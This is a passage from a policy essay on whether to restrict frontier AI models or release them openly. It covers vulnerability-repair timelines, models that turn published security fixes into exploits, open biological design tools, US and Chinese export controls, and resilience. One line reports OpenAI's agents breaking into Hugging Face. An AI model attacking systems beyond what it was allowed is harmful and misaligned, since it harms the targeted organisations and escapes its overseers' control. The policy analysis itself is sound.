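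A restriction may also slow repairs, because some of the people who would make them can't use the model. If it halved the repair rate until the open model arrived, defenders would fix only 3,000 flaws in time, but total exposure would still fall by about half. A restriction that cut repairs to a tenth would achieve very little. So it matters whether a programme like Glasswing reaches the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

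Glasswing is close to a real version of this example. Fasano and colleagues say its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they regard GLM-5.3, which arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, as the first model to give attackers easy access to similar abilities. But after a flaw is found, the software's owner still has to write a fix, and users have to install it.

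Attackers may act before users have installed a fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. If fixes in the example took a month to reach users, fixes for only 5,000 flaws would have reached them after six months. Another 1,000 flaws would have a public fix that most people had not installed, and those might be the easiest to attack.

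The example also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep writing and the old ones that this model missed but the next will find, so defenders need another head start with each new model. And it treats every flaw as equally harmful, although an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid may need only one.

### Biological tools that are already open

Biology has no similar repair rate, and defences can take years to build. If an open model that could guide an attacker through making a pathogen were released six months after a restricted one, most of the defensive preparation would be unfinished.

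Many of the specialised AI models that biologists use, such as those that design proteins, were never restricted, and most are already open-weight. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. A company can train its chatbot to refuse questions about viruses, but that does not restrict a protein design tool that a university published for other scientists.

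Closing the tools would also have a drawback for safety. NTI (2026) notes that limiting access may prevent some misuse but makes it harder to see what the models can do, which regulators need to know.

RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (8 December 2026) proposes an "if-then" approach. Policymakers would decide in advance which capabilities are hazardous and what they will do when a tool reaches each threshold, so that the debate does not start only after a dangerous tool exists. RAND says that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances, and that policymakers cannot respond in near real time under existing rules.

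Once a developer has published a tool's weights, nobody can restrict access to it, even if researchers later discover that it has crossed a threshold. The threshold would have to trigger a response before release, while the tool was still some way short of being dangerous. Otherwise, the response would have to come at a later step, such as stricter screening of DNA orders.

### Who could stop an open release

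The American government has so far not restricted open models. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models did not cover open ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". A ban would have been hard to make effective in any case, because the best open models are Chinese.

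China's government has more influence over them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one aim and that most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

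The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. This is sensible, since a licence cannot bring back a file that people around the world have copied. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. That may mean quick approval, but it could also let officials stop a release, which no American agency can do with a Chinese model. How much this widens coverage will depend on whether officials ever refuse a licence.

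The Chinese draft also differs from the American order against Fable in what it restricts. It covers running a restricted model abroad, but does not count a foreigner's use of one through a website, app or programming interface as an export. This better reflects the difference between hosted and released models, because a company can still monitor foreigners who use its hosted model and cut off their access.

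In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that partial measures will keep leading to stricter ones. They say a government serious about stopping dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open models, then access to hosted ones, and might eventually license research. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, and the June order partly supports it, because a rule about foreign users led to a public product being switched off for everyone.

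### The danger of a few gatekeepers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave an early version of the main objection to closed models in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies and governments that kept full access, and that this imbalance could itself be catastrophic if AI became extremely powerful. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the technology and build defences.

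Some of what he feared has happened on a small scale. By late 2026 a few companies decided which security firms could use the best tools, and the US government had chosen, without publishing its criteria, which organisations could use Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes the same complaint and says small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai profits from this argument. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records a warning about GLM-5.3 and similar models from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also had a commercial reason for making it.

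Open models also protect users from those who control access to restricted models. AISI notes that people can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. A European power company that does not want the US government to review its security tests could use Kimi instead of applying for access to Mythos.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that claim is overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, whereas a hospital cannot.

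Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model immediately, and most hospitals do not. Howard's hope that many well-meaning users will outweigh a few bad ones is plausible for attacks on software, where one person's fix can protect millions, but much less so for a contagious disease.

Open release only partly solves the problem of concentrated power. The companies with the best restricted models still have capabilities that nobody else will get for months, and that lead may matter more as AI progress speeds up. But a lead of a few months is much less dangerous than a permanent monopoly, and it stays that short partly because open developers keep catching up.

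### Preparing for models that everyone will have

Kapoor and Narayanan call restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If training suddenly became much cheaper, the restriction could fail all at once, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on it instead of preparing. They would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

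Their best example is computer security. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people to report flaws. For years, free tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited most because they know their own systems and can test them thoroughly.

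This is encouraging, but the older tools mostly found flaws and left a skilled person to turn them into attacks, while Mythos and GLM-5.3 can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the earlier change was rough and that teenagers could knock major websites offline. They accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less practical as more developers can build them, so society should also reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. Society can make harmful uses less likely, defend against them when they happen, and repair the damage afterwards. For example, a hospital could keep backups that let it reopen within a day of a ransomware attack, whichever model the attacker had used.

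Such measures have an advantage over vetting because nobody has to guess who is dangerous. They also protect against attackers who don't use AI. But they need money and work from thousands of organisations, whereas the Commerce Secretary could restrict Fable with one letter. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason governments neglect resilience. Restriction is quicker to order, and most of its burden seems to fall on AI companies.

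Preparation also requires some idea of how an attack would happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Recording them in advance is useful because supporters and opponents of open models would probably both claim that a real attack proved them right. Including distributors is also useful because the websites that host open models make decisions about them too.

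### Refusals when an alternative exists

Miessler's argument about friction is the best reason for a popular chatbot to refuse a request that an open model will soon fulfill, because the argument doesn't depend on the alternative being out of reach. Most people use the model that comes with an app they already have. Many would not know how to choose an open model, and they could not run the largest ones at home. GLM-5.3, for instance, has 320 billion parameters, so most individuals would have to rent computing or find a company that hosts it. An unmodified open model might also refuse an openly malicious request, as GLM-5.2 usually did in CAISI's tests.

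Nobody has measured how many people give up after an AI model refuses to help them. The nearest evidence comes from restrictions on gas and pesticides, and it applies best to people acting on impulse. If nine in ten of those people gave up, refusals by the most popular models would prevent a great deal of harm, even if an equally capable open model were available. Refusals would almost never stop a criminal gang that could hire someone to set up the open model. As costs fall, fewer people will need to hire anyone to do this.
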